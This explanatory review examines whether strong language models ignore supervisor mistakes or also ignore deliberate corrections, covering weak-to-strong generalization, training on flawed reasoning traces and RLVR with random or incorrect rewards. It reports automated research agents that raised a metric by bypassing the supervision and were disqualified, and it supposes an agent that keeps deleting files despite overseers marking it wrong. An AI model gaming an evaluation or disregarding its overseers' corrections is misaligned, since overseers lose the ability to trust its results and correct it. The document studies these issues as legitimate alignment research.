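# Robustness to supervisor error and insensitivity to supervisor intent in strong AI models

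## What does it mean to ignore a supervisor's error, or a supervisor's intent?

Large language models first learn to predict large amounts of text. Developers then steer them with labelled examples, worked solutions, scores and comments. These signals contain mistakes, but strong models often end up better than the signals, as if they had disregarded the mistakes.

Suppose a worked solution in the training data rounds 2.5 to 2. A model trained on it is later asked to round 2.5 and answers 3, as most people would. If the 2 was a slip, the model was robust to a mistake. But the solution's author may have been teaching "round half to even", the default convention in binary floating-point arithmetic, which rounds a tie to the nearest even number, so 2.5 becomes 2 and 3.5 becomes 4. In that case, the model ignored an instruction. The training example and the model's answer are the same in both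 cases.

The supervisor is the person, model or automatic grader whose signal (labels, worked solutions, rewards or comments) trains or steers another model, the student. A strong student is more capable than its supervisor. The student's prior is what it would answer, and how confidently, before it receives the signal (here 3, with near certainty). The supervisor's intent is the behaviour the supervisor is trying to bring about, whether or not the signal expresses it well. A supervisor error is a signal that departs from that intent, so the 2 is an error only if the supervisor meant 3. A deliberate correction is a signal that contradicts the student's prior and that the supervisor means the student to follow.

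Error and intent are hard to separate when a supervisor sincerely believes something false. The natural response is to say that the supervisor intended to give the right answer but gave a wrong one. That seems fair for a mislabelled sum, but the same reasoning could be used to justify a student model ignoring almost any correction.

We can explain in two ways why the student keeps answering 3 when the supervisor's answer is 2. On the inference reading, the student has worked out that the supervisor meant 3. On the insensitivity reading, the student answers 3 because its prior favors 3, and it would do so even if the supervisor had meant 2.

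Another kind of student, the imitator, copies both errors and corrections. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes one in a thought experiment about an AI system that guards a diamond and answers questions about whether the diamond is still there. People train the system on cases simple enough for them to judge. Training might produce a "direct translator", which reports what the system itself has inferred about the room, or a "human simulator", which reports what a person watching the camera footage would conclude. The two give identical answers on training data without mistakes, and differ only later, when someone tampers with the camera in a way no person could detect. If the people who label the data make even one mistake, training favours the simulator, because the simulator reproduces the mistake.

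The table gives each student's answer when it next rounds 2.5. The right-hand column assumes the supervisor left some clue to the convention, such as a line stating it, or other solutions that round both 3.5 and 4.5 to 4.

| Student | The 2 was a slip | The 2 taught "round half to even" |
|---|---|---|
| Infers intent | 3, as intended | 2, as intended |
| Follows its prior | 3, as intended | 3, correction ignored |
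| Imitates | 2, error copied | 2, as intended |

An experiment can identify an imitator using only the supervisor's slips. To distinguish a student that infers intent from one that follows its prior, the experiment also needs deliberate corrections, and it should count both the errors the student adopts and the corrections it follows. Real students probably mix these behaviors, and the same model could infer intent on one topic and follow its prior on another.

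Under the inference reading, the student has a difficult task. Christiano pointed out in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* that a learner can do better than the person it learns from only if it has a model of that person's mistakes. The learner uses this model to determine which parts of the person's behaviour to keep and which to throw out. A learner that only predicts the person, even perfectly, can do no more than imitate them.

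Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone cannot supply that model. They split a person into a reward function, which encodes what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes the person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward, because a planner can output the observed behaviour whatever the reward. A preference for simple explanations does not rule out such absurd pairs of planner and reward, which are among the simplest available. For any reasonable account of a person, there is also another of about the same complexity with the reward reversed. In the rounding case, a careful supervisor who wants 2 and a careless one who wants 3 both explain the worked solution.

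Armstrong and Mindermann's solution is to add assumptions about what counts as a mistake. People evidently share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about when somebody has acted irrationally. A model trained on a lot of human writing has probably learned many of them too, so the theorem does not rule out the inference reading. It does mean that any judgment that the supervisor slipped depends partly on assumptions the student had before receiving the signal.

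### How supervision reaches a model

In fine-tuning, the supervisor supplies an answer (a label) or a worked solution (a reasoning trace), and training adjusts the weights of the model, called the student, to make that text more probable. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the student gave to the supervisor's text. A student that gives 3 a probability of 99% and 2 a probability of 1% incurs a loss of about 0.01 on the label 3 and about 4.6 on the label 2, so the surprising label changes the weights much more. Nothing in this objective refers to what the supervisor intended. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, observed that with infinite data, fitting a weak supervisor's labels should end in perfect imitation. *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* (2025), a forum post of the same title, argues that a sufficiently strong student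 will also come to imitate its supervisor perfectly, at least given enough data. In practice the data are finite and training is short, so the student's prior tendencies can still affect its answers.

In reinforcement learning, the student writes its own answers, the supervisor scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. When the feedback comes from people, they usually compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the student then trains on the reward model's scores. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check accepts or rejects each answer. Either way, the student receives a score for its own answer and never sees the one the supervisor had in mind. This can make it hard to correct the student. For example, a student that always rounds 2.5 to 3 never produces the 2 that a half-to-even grader would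 reward, so it gets the same low score each time and never learns which answer would score higher.

Comments in a conversation don't change the model's weights. The supervisor writes "ties go to the even number here" or pastes a few solved examples into the prompt, and the model conditions its next answer on that text. The effect ordinarily ends with the conversation. A comment can state the supervisor's intent outright, which a bare label or score cannot do, so if the model keeps answering 3 after a clear comment, it is hard to attribute that to robustness.

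### Performance gap recovered

Much of the evidence for robustness comes from work on weak-to-strong generalization, in which a strong student trained only on a weaker supervisor's labels outperforms that supervisor. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI, who named the phenomenon, described their aim as getting the student to learn what the supervisor intended without copying its mistakes. They added a term to the loss that reinforced the student's confidence in its own predictions, even where these contradicted the labels. This term serves the supervisor's intent if the student's prior already agrees with it, but pushes the student further from that intent if the prior disagrees.

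"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" measures success by performance gap recovered, which is calculated from three accuracies, all scored against the correct answers. The first is the supervisor's accuracy, and the second is the strong student model's accuracy after training on the supervisor's labels. The third is a ceiling, the accuracy the same strong model reaches when it trains on correct labels.

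Performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the model trained on correct labels 80%, the student has recovered 15 of the 20 points in the gap, or 0.75. A value of 0 means the student does no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it matches the model trained on correct labels.

Now suppose that every wrong label in the data is an accident. The answer the supervisor intended is then the true answer to every question, so a student that works out what the supervisor meant gets the same score as one that answers from its own knowledge. Even a student that learned nothing from the labels would score 0.75 if it could already answer 75% of the questions.

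A student that ignores a supervisor's deliberate correction can score much lower than one that adopts it. Suppose a test has 100 problems, 20 of which require rounding a tie such as 2.5 or 4.5, where rounding half up and rounding half to even give different answers. Two students each get 75 right when the answer key rounds half up: 60 of the 80 ordinary problems and 15 of the 20 ties. Then the supervisor teaches half to even, and the key changes to match. A student that adopts the new convention can still get 75. A student that follows its prior still gets the 60 ordinary problems right, but gains at most the 5 ties it previously got wrong, so it scores between 60% and 65%. If the supervisor and the ceiling stay at 60% and 80%, the fraction of the gap between them that this student recovers drops from 0.75 to at most 0.25.

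Researchers still use this measure. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues (April 2026), reports giving nine AI agents the job of finding training methods that raise it. On a dataset of chat preferences, the agents reached 0.97, compared with 0.23 for two human researchers who had spent a week tuning earlier methods. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), one agent noticed that the most common answer to each math problem was usually correct, so it skipped the weak teacher and told the strong model to always choose that answer. On a coding task, an agent ran the programs against tests to see which ones worked. The researchers disqualified both entries. The episode is good evidence that a method can raise the score without using the supervision at all, but weak evidence about how a student treats its labels in ordinary training, because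 the agents devised these tricks while searching for a method.

### Answers set by facts and answers set by the supervisor

The right answer to a fact-set task, such as computing 17 × 24, is the same whoever is supervising. The supervisor nearly always wants that answer, so a student that knows arithmetic will satisfy the supervisor's intent without having to consider it. The right answer to a supervisor-set task is whatever the supervisor wants. Examples include which rounding rule a ledger uses, how formal a letter should be, and whether a software agent may delete files without asking. Even a good prior can be badly wrong about these. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* describes a whole document of such choices, which defines how the company wants its models to follow instructions, resolve conflicts and respect users' freedom. A student could know a great deal about the world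 and still be unable to derive that document's contents. Rounding to the nearest integer belongs partly to each class, because every rule rounds 2.7 to 3 but the supervisor has to decide whether 2.5 becomes 2 or 3.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) tests how much a prior can do without a supervisor by fine-tuning models on labels they generated themselves. The algorithm searches for a set of labels that follows simple consistency rules (two different answers to one question cannot both be true) and in which the model can predict each label from all the others. Fine-tuning on these labels worked as well as fine-tuning on the benchmarks' correct labels, both for checking solutions to mathematics problems and on a test of common misconceptions. The researchers then invented a supervisor who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. A 70-billion-parameter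 Llama model, told only to judge which of two poems was better, did no better than guessing at matching this supervisor's preferences.

This was almost unavoidable, because nothing in the task revealed the supervisor's taste. Preferences that many people share are easier to elicit. When the task was to pick the more helpful and harmless of two replies, the same algorithm beat training on crowdsourced human labels, presumably because ordinary text contains so much information about what people find helpful. A model's prior can therefore sometimes be enough to meet a target set by a supervisor, but problems arise when that supervisor wants something most people would not.

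Even for a question of fact, someone has to specify which fact they want. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, took public statements with two uncorrelated labels, factual accuracy and political stance, and used the prompt to say which one to predict. They tested methods that use no labels and methods that use labels only from an easier task. Most did well when the prompt asked for political stance and poorly when it asked for accuracy, because political stance was the most salient feature to the model. The model was Llama 3.1 8B, which is small and old by the standards of late 2026, and it answered without a reasoning trace, so a current model may well follow the prompt better. Still, the failure fits the insensitivity reading, because the predictions tracked something other than the target stated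 in the prompt.

Plans for overseeing AI systems depend on being able to correct them later. In the new constitution it introduced for its model Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asked Claude not to undermine people's ability to oversee and correct its values and behaviour. One reason Anthropic gave was that current models can act harmfully because of mistaken beliefs or flawed values. Such corrections contradict the student's prior, and many concern matters that the supervisor decides.

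Suppose an agent has learned to delete stale files, which is harmless according to its prior, and its overseers begin to mark deletions as wrong. An agent that infers intent should stop once it is clear that the overseers mean it. An agent that follows its prior may ignore the new marks as it ignored its annotators' mistakes, and the overseers could not have foreseen this from its earlier scores on arithmetic or code. An agent that imitates its overseers would stop deleting files, but it would obey a mistaken order just as readily, and it would report only what they would have concluded themselves.

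## What do strong models pick up from wrong labels and wrong reasoning?

A student can score higher than its supervisor and still copy many of the supervisor's mistakes. To find out how many, researchers have to look separately at the questions the supervisor got wrong. Burns and colleagues did this in 2023. They trained small models from the GPT-4 family on correct labels, used them to label new questions from 22 yes-or-no language tasks, and fine-tuned larger models, up to GPT-4 itself, on the small models' labels. Then they counted how often student and supervisor gave the same answer to a fresh set of test questions.

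The student often agreed with the supervisor on more questions than the supervisor got right, so they must have shared some errors. If the supervisor is right on 70 of 100 questions and the student agrees with it on 80, at least 10 of the shared answers must be wrong.

The researchers then measured the student's agreement with the supervisor separately for questions the supervisor got right and those it got wrong. Agreement on the wrong answers is the error adoption rate, the share of the supervisor's errors that the student reproduces on later tests. Larger students reproduced fewer of these errors than smaller ones, which was surprising because training pushed every student to match the labels and the larger ones had more capacity to do so.

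The trend is hard to interpret, though, because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. A student that doesn't know the answer and guesses wrong will seem to have adopted the supervisor's error. Larger models know more answers, so they would match fewer of the supervisor's errors even if size had no effect on copying. Comparing each student with the same model trained on correct labels, using only the questions the supervisor got wrong, would help separate copying from ignorance.

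Changes in accuracy during training give a clearer sign of copying. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. Stopping each run at its best point would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the performance gap on the language tasks, but finding that point requires the correct answers, so this isn't possible in practice. Presumably the students at first answered largely from what they already knew, then took on more of the supervisor's errors as training went on. The extra loss term that reinforces a student's own confident answers reduced this effect, mainly by making students copy fewer mistakes.

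### Random errors and predictable errors

Two supervisors that are wrong equally often can affect a student very differently. Burns and colleagues showed this with simple classifiers that read a language model's internal representation of science questions. The student could use the whole representation and the supervisor only part of it, so the student could reproduce every answer the supervisor gave, right or wrong. After training on 13,000 of the supervisor's labels, the student had copied many of the errors and was hardly more accurate than the supervisor.

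The researchers then replaced those labels with correct ones and randomly flipped some until accuracy was the same as before. A student trained on these labels became much more accurate than the labels. In another run, they randomly flipped some of the supervisor's own labels. The student learned the systematic errors but not the random ones, so it ended up about as accurate as the supervisor had been without the flips.

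Random errors cancel out because they have no pattern to learn. If a random 30% of labels are wrong, about 70% of the labels in any large group of similar questions are still right. The student minimizes its loss on that group by giving the right answer a probability of about 0.7, so it will be right if it picks the more probable answer. It doesn't need to know what the supervisor intended or have a prior opinion about the answer. Robustness to random errors is therefore no evidence for either the inference reading or the insensitivity reading.

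The pattern of errors also mattered when Burns and colleagues fine-tuned whole models. They made several sets of labels with the same number of errors, placed on different questions, such as random ones, the longest ones, or those a strong model most confidently got right. When the errors were on the longest questions, students quickly learned to get those questions wrong. When the errors were random, students' accuracy often kept improving throughout training. In an extreme version, the researchers wrote the supervisor's label into the question, so students could copy it without any skill. The average share of the performance gap that students recovered fell from about 0.2 to 0.002.

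This matters for human supervisors because a language model has read a huge amount of human writing but little that would help it predict a small model's mistakes. Burns and colleagues warned that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, and so might easily copy human errors, in which case their results could be too optimistic. By Christiano's point about goal inference, a model that can predict a person's errors could also discount them, but training on that person's labels rewards copying them.

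### Training on traces with wrong answers

Most of the recent evidence comes from worked solutions. In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) had small models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family solve competition mathematics problems. They sorted the reasoning traces by whether the final answer was right and fine-tuned larger Qwen2.5 models on them. The table shows average accuracy on five tests, four in mathematics and one in science.

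| Student | Supervisor | Before training | Wrong answers only | All traces | Right answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1.5B | 30.71% | 43.77% | 45.57% | 50.76% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7B | 35.91% | 50.28% | 50.02% | 53.18% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 14B | 38.92% | 55.94% | 58.73% | 59.83% |

(For the 14B student trained on right answers, the paper's text gives 53.53%, but the five test scores average to 53.18%.)

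Training on wrong answers alone produced between 65% and 83% of the improvement from training on right answers. The 7B student scored far above its supervisor (30.86%), while the 14B student only matched its own (50.47%).

The supervisor wrote only one trace per problem, so the wrong traces all came from problems it had failed, which were probably harder. Yu, Liang and colleagues made a closer comparison in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) by drawing 16 traces for each of 3,000 problems from one model, Qwen3-4B. This gave them 22,222 traces with right answers and 25,778 with wrong ones. Across several students, training on the wrong traces improved mathematics 94.7% as much as training on the right ones. With only 512 right traces, adding five times as many wrong ones raised a small student's accuracy from 20.4% to 26.4%.

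Yu and colleagues also tested students on the problems they had trained on, where memorizing the wrong answers should have made accuracy collapse. The accuracy of the base version of Qwen3-4B rose from 13.1% to 34.6% after training on wrong traces, compared with 36.4% after training on right ones.

Of the studies of worked solutions, this one comes closest to measuring error adoption, but only indirectly. The student still got about 65% of the training problems wrong, and the accuracy figure doesn't show how many of those answers matched wrong answers in its training data. A problem could have up to 16 wrong traces with different final answers, which would leave no single error to memorize. The supervisor also wasn't weak, because 46% of its traces were right, a higher share than the student got right even after training.

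### How much of a wrong trace is wrong?

A trace with a wrong answer can consist almost entirely of good reasoning, so these results don't show that the students ignored the errors. Yuan and colleagues reprint a trace for a problem that involves counting the sequences of up to ten subsets of the numbers 1 to 10, each subset contained in the next, and giving the last digit of the total. The supervisor correctly derived that there are (n + 1)^10 sequences of length n, so the total is 2^10 + 3^10 + … + 11^10. It then got the last digits of nine of the ten powers right, but gave the last digit of 5^10 as 0 instead of 5, which made its final answer 0 instead of 5.

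Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, checked by hand ten traces with wrong answers and ten with right answers from each of two models. Of the 20 traces with wrong answers, 13 had only minor problems. Of the 20 with right answers, 6 contained seriously flawed reasoning. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that a trace's final answer is a poor indicator of the quality of its reasoning. That would make the small difference between students trained on "right" and "wrong" traces less surprising, because the two sets of traces were not so different.

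An imitator could therefore produce much the same results. If it copied the subset solution, it would learn a correct counting argument, nine correct last digits and one wrong one. The next wrong trace would contain a different mistake, so the mistakes would tend to average out like random label errors, while the correct steps would reinforce one another.

### Format, length and familiar style

A student can also benefit from a flawed trace in ways that have little to do with the trace's mathematics. Before training, the Qwen2.5-Math-7B student scored 14.14% on GPQA, a graduate-level science test with four options per question. Guessing would score about 25%, so the model probably often failed to give its answer in a form the scoring program could read. After training on wrong traces, it scored 35.86%. This gain accounts for a third of the student's average improvement.

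The student also wrote longer answers after training. On one set of competition problems, training on unsorted traces from the 1.5B supervisor raised the average length from 883 to 1,546 tokens (words or pieces of words). Longer reasoning often helps with such problems, so a student could improve just by learning to write more.

Yuan and colleagues compared supervisors trained with reinforcement learning on reasoning with others that were not. The student of a 1.5B supervisor with this training scored 71.2% on competition mathematics, while the student of a 32B supervisor without it scored 67.2%. This suggests that how a supervisor sets out its work can matter more than its size. But the researchers did not vary the soundness of the reasoning while holding format and length fixed, so format or length could explain much of what the students gained from wrong traces.

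Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, show how much format can help. They fine-tuned OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, on eight neatly laid-out, three-line examples of false addition, such as 655 + 115 = 26. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning (RLVR) on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, and counted a test problem as solved if either of two attempts was right. The model solved 69.30% of the test problems, compared with 35.00% after the same reinforcement learning without fine-tuning, and 60.71% when it was first fine-tuned on thousands of correct solutions instead.

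Eight false sums are very unlikely to have improved the model's arithmetic, but they did show where to put the working and the answer, which probably made the reinforcement learning more effective. The errors still had an effect. Before the reinforcement learning, models fine-tuned on false sums scored up to 16.51 percentage points lower than models fine-tuned on true ones.

Yu and colleagues trained students only on problems they could already solve at least seven times out of eight, to try to rule out that the students were learning new mathematics. The students still improved on other problems. Puduppully and Iyer (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, used synthetic arithmetic problems whose solutions a program can check step by step. Models trained on traces swapped between problems still answered problems of the same kind with high accuracy, so they cannot have depended much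 on each trace matching its problem.

Familiar wording also helps. Chandra and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, on solutions to competition problems. Training on correct solutions written by people brought its accuracy to 17%. Training on a larger Gemma model's solutions brought it to 19% if they ended in wrong answers and to 23% if they ended in right ones. The small model's loss at the start of training was 0.86 on the human solutions and just under 0.6 on the larger model's, so it could already predict the larger model's wording much better. When the researchers had the larger model paraphrase the human solutions without changing their content, the small model's accuracy rose from 17% to 20%. Part of the advantage of wrong traces over human solutions therefore seems to come from style.

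### When the reasoning itself is false

Chandra and colleagues asked the larger Gemma model for solutions that were wrong throughout, to test what happens when there is little sound reasoning to learn from. In one problem, 32 gallons of lemonade take 24 lemons, and the task is to find how many lemons 4 gallons take. The flawed solution multiplies the ratio of lemons to gallons by the square root of 24 and later divides by the cube root of 4. The researchers mixed such solutions with ones that reached right answers and trained Gemma-2-2B on the mixture.

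| Share of fully flawed solutions | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student's accuracy | 23% | 18% | 14% | 12% | 8% |

The researchers call 25% a tolerable share because the student still did about as well as one trained on human solutions, though it scored five points lower than with the unmixed set. When trained only on flawed solutions, it scored 8%, down from 12% before any training. The starting loss was almost the same on the flawed solutions (0.59) as on those with right answers (0.57), so style cannot explain this decline, and the student must have been using the false content.

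This student was much weaker than its supervisor and could solve few of the problems on its own, so it had little knowledge to offset the errors. A stronger student might have lost less. Right answers also had a much larger advantage in Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Gemma-2-2B began at 0% and reached 16% after training on wrong answers and 36% after training on right ones. A failed Countdown attempt probably contains fewer steps worth learning than a failed algebra solution.

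Misra and colleagues controlled the errors more closely, using a program that changed one equation in a correct GSM8K solution, for example by multiplying where the solution should divide, and carried the consequences through to the final answer. They varied the type of error, its position and the share of solutions affected, and fine-tuned OLMo-2-1B in 361 different setups. The model solved 43.61% of test problems after training on clean solutions. It averaged 13.80% when every solution was corrupt, and scored close to zero in the worst setup.

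They also tried correct reasoning with a wrong final answer, which did more damage on average than wrong reasoning with a wrong answer. This counts against the inference reading, because a model that inferred its supervisor's intent should detect this kind of error most easily, given that the reasoning contains the correct answer. At least in a model this small, fine-tuning seems to have produced something closer to imitation.

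After fine-tuning, Misra and colleagues trained the models further with RLVR. Even the model with the worst start came within two percentage points of the roughly 60% reached from clean solutions. This is encouraging for anyone with a few bad solutions in their data and a reliable way to check answers. The student had still absorbed the errors during fine-tuning, and RLVR undid the damage by accurately rewarding correct answers.

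A student trained on answers alone sees none of the supervisor's sound reasoning steps. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, compared students trained on a weaker model's full solutions to GSM8K problems with students trained only on its answers. When the supervisor answered without reasoning, it was right 14.6% of the time. The student trained on those answers scored 13.64%, although the same model reached 30.93% when trained on correct answers. The student got about 13 fewer of the 1,319 test problems right than its supervisor, which could be chance, but it clearly gained nothing from being the stronger model.

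Shi and colleagues think that reasoning helps because the student can check each step. The results for full solutions support this only weakly, since the student scored 75.2% and its supervisor 74.8%, with a ceiling of 80.36%. Cleaner supervision helped much more. The researchers had the supervisor attempt each problem ten times, took its most common answer, and dropped problems on which fewer than 70% of the attempts agreed. The student then scored 80.28%, almost at the ceiling. Cleaning up the solutions should have changed very little if the student had already been ignoring the wrong ones.

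With both labels and worked solutions, students seem to learn errors that follow a pattern or make up most of their training data, but not scattered ones. The program that corrupted the GSM8K solutions repeated the same few kinds of change, so the student could learn them, whereas the errors in ordinary wrong traces differ from problem to problem and are surrounded by correct steps. This difference may not hold to the same extent for the best current models, which are far stronger than even the largest students in these studies.

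A deliberate correction follows a pattern too. A supervisor who teaches "round half to even" changes the answer to many ties in the same way, much as Burns and colleagues flipped the labels of the longest questions. Students learned those flips quickly, which gives some reason to expect that they would also learn the rounding rule from enough examples. But no supervisor wanted the flips, and following them lowered a student's accuracy score. Many of the students also had weak priors about the problems. None of the experiments tests whether a student that is almost certain 2.5 rounds to 3 would learn to answer 2 from a supervisor who intends that answer.

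## Does reinforcement learning with wrong rewards show the same robustness?

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check scores the student's own answers, so the student has no flawed text to copy, unlike in training on wrong traces. But if the check's stored reference answer is wrong, the check rejects right answers and may reward wrong ones. In 2025, researchers reported that one model improved nearly as much with wrong rewards as with accurate ones, and that it improved even when rewards were assigned at random. Later work has cast doubt on much of this.

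### One step of GRPO

Most of these experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024. One step on one problem works as follows.

1. The student writes a group of answers, often 16.
2. The check gives each answer a reward of 1 if it matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't.
3. Each answer gets an "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.
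4. Training makes the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely, and those in answers with a negative advantage less likely. "Clipping" limits the change. Once a token's probability has moved by a set proportion (usually 20%) from its value when the student wrote the answers, training stops pushing it further that way.

A wrong reference enters at the second step. Suppose the problem is 17 × 24, which equals 408. Of the student's 16 answers, 12 are 408, three are 398 and one is 418. With the correct reference, each right answer gets an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73. If the reference is mistakenly 398, the three answers that match it get 2.08 and the other 13, including all the right ones, get −0.48, so training moves the student towards 398.

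If the reference is 511, no answer matches it, so every reward equals the mean of 0 and the student learns nothing from the problem. In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call a wrong reference "active" if the student sometimes produces it and "inactive" if it never does. An inactive reference can't mislead the student, however the student reasons about its supervisor.

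### Improvement from random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025, published at ICML 2026), Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialized in mathematics, with five different rewards. They tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, where it scored 49.4% before training.

| Reward | What earned a reward of 1 | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| True | The correct answer | 29.1 |
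| Majority vote | The model's own most common answer before training | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | A wrong answer that had won the majority vote | 24.1 |
| Random | Anything, with a probability of 50% | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer inside the box that the prompt asked for | 13.8 |

Other models responded differently. OLMo2-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, gained substantially only from true rewards. Meta's Llama3.1-8B-Instruct gained from true and majority-vote rewards, but not from the other three.

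The random reward best distinguishes the two readings. A coin flip carries no information about the problem, the answer or what anyone wanted, so the student can't have improved by working out its supervisor's intent. It also can't have improved because most of the rewarded answers happened to be right, since most of the penalized answers would then be right too, and the effects of the rewards and penalties would cancel out on average.

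Shao and colleagues looked for the cause in how the model already answered questions. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output. It was right 60.9% of the time when it wrote code and 28.0% when it reasoned only in words. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. The researchers got much of the benefit without any training by making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised its score to 64.4%. The same opening cut Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%.

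Code explained only part of the improvement. When the researchers rewarded only answers without Python, the format reward stopped helping, but the incorrect reward worked as well as before on MATH-500. They suggest that training also encouraged other useful habits, such as not repeating the same text.

Shao and colleagues think random rewards strengthen a model's existing habits because of clipping, which limits how much an update can raise a token's probability. If the limit is a 20% increase, a token with a probability of 85% can never reach it, because that would take the probability to 102%. A token with a probability of 2% reaches the limit at 2.4%. Random rewards can therefore raise the probability of common tokens more freely than that of rare ones, and over many steps the model drifts towards what it already tended to write. When the researchers turned clipping off, accuracy no longer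 rose reliably, although some runs improved by chance.

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment and found nearly the opposite. Accuracy often improved without clipping and could fall with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that its contribution was at most about a seventeenth the size of the ordinary update. They also trained a Llama model that had learned from the outputs of a stronger reasoning model. Without clipping, random rewards raised its score from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, but training then became unstable and accuracy collapsed.

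Their explanation is that random rewards do less damage to a stronger model. If a group of G answers contains n right ones, random rewards reduce the total advantage of the right answers by an expected n(G − n)/G (before dividing by the standard deviation). In a group of 16, that is 4 when eight answers are right and 1.75 when 14 are. But accurate rewards would have given the right answers exactly this total, so on average random rewards destroy the whole signal at every level of ability. The formula may explain why training is steadier for strong models, but it doesn't explain why they improve.

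The mechanism is therefore unsettled, but on both accounts any improvement comes from the optimization process acting on abilities the model already had. This is the clearest known case of a student improving for reasons unrelated to what its supervisor communicated.

### How large was the improvement?

The size of the gain depends on the starting score, which critics think was too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including "Spurious Rewards", with official or standardized results for the same models, and found that the papers' scores were significantly lower. In several cases, the trained model's reported score was below the untrained model's score under proper evaluation. Much of the apparent progress could therefore come from the model learning to handle an awkward prompt or answer format.

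The appendix to "Spurious Rewards" lends this some support. The untrained model scored 49.4% with its default prompt, but between 55.8% and 63.2% with three other sensible prompts. When the researchers put a paragraph of meaningless Latin placeholder text before each question, it scored 68.8%. Training with random rewards brought it to about 70.8%, only two points higher. True rewards brought it to about 78.5%, so they probably did teach it something that a change of prompt could not. (These comparisons are rough, because the trained models used the default prompt.)

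The reported gain from random rewards also changed between versions of the work. It was 15.8 points in *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, a post by co-author Nathan Lambert in the newsletter Interconnects, and 21.4 points in the paper. In the current abstract, Shao and colleagues say that gains from random rewards do not reflect "genuine capability improvements".

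Another possibility is that the model had seen the test problems during training. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, and gave the correct answer to 53.6% of these incomplete problems. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a set of problems published after the Qwen model, its figures fell to 0% and 2%. This is hard to explain unless MATH-500 problems and their solutions were in Qwen's training data.

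Wu and colleagues then wrote a program that generates arithmetic problems from random numbers and operations, so that no model could have memorized them. A typical problem combines squares, fractions and brackets in five or ten steps. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these problems, accurate rewards improved it steadily, beyond what the original model could reach. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable improvement. Inverted rewards, which went only to wrong answers, quickly destroyed its ability to do the problems.

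This is good evidence that random rewards don't generally improve mathematical reasoning. It is weaker evidence that memorization explains the whole gain on MATH-500, because long arithmetic differs from competition mathematics in ways besides novelty, and a habit that helps with one may not help with the other. Shao and colleagues' results on AIME, a hard American competition, are consistent with Wu and colleagues'. On the 2025 edition, which was held after the models' release, rewards other than the true one changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points, whereas random and incorrect rewards had each added 10.2 points on the 2024 edition.

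Chen and colleagues argue against memorization as the explanation, because their Llama model improved while a smaller Qwen model that had probably also seen the test did not. But they note that both the original Llama model and the model that taught it show signs of having seen MATH-500, so the comparison doesn't rule out memorization. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) claims to have found the layers of the Qwen network through which random or wrong rewards trigger recall of memorized answers. However, the paper counts a question as memorized if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes part of what needs to be shown.

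It matters little for robustness whether the student was recalling solutions, writing more code or adjusting to its prompt, because all of these come from its prior. The result is consistent with insensitivity to supervisor intent, but it doesn't show that the student would resist a correction, since random rewards never consistently favour answers that conflict with its prior.

### Rewarding answers that really are wrong

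Incorrect rewards are a better test than random ones, because they consistently favour particular wrong answers. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, the student scored only five points lower with incorrect rewards than with true ones. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked 20 of the supposedly wrong labels and found that eight were correct. Sometimes a problem had several valid answers and the answer key listed only one. In other cases, the checking software failed to recognize the same answer written differently.

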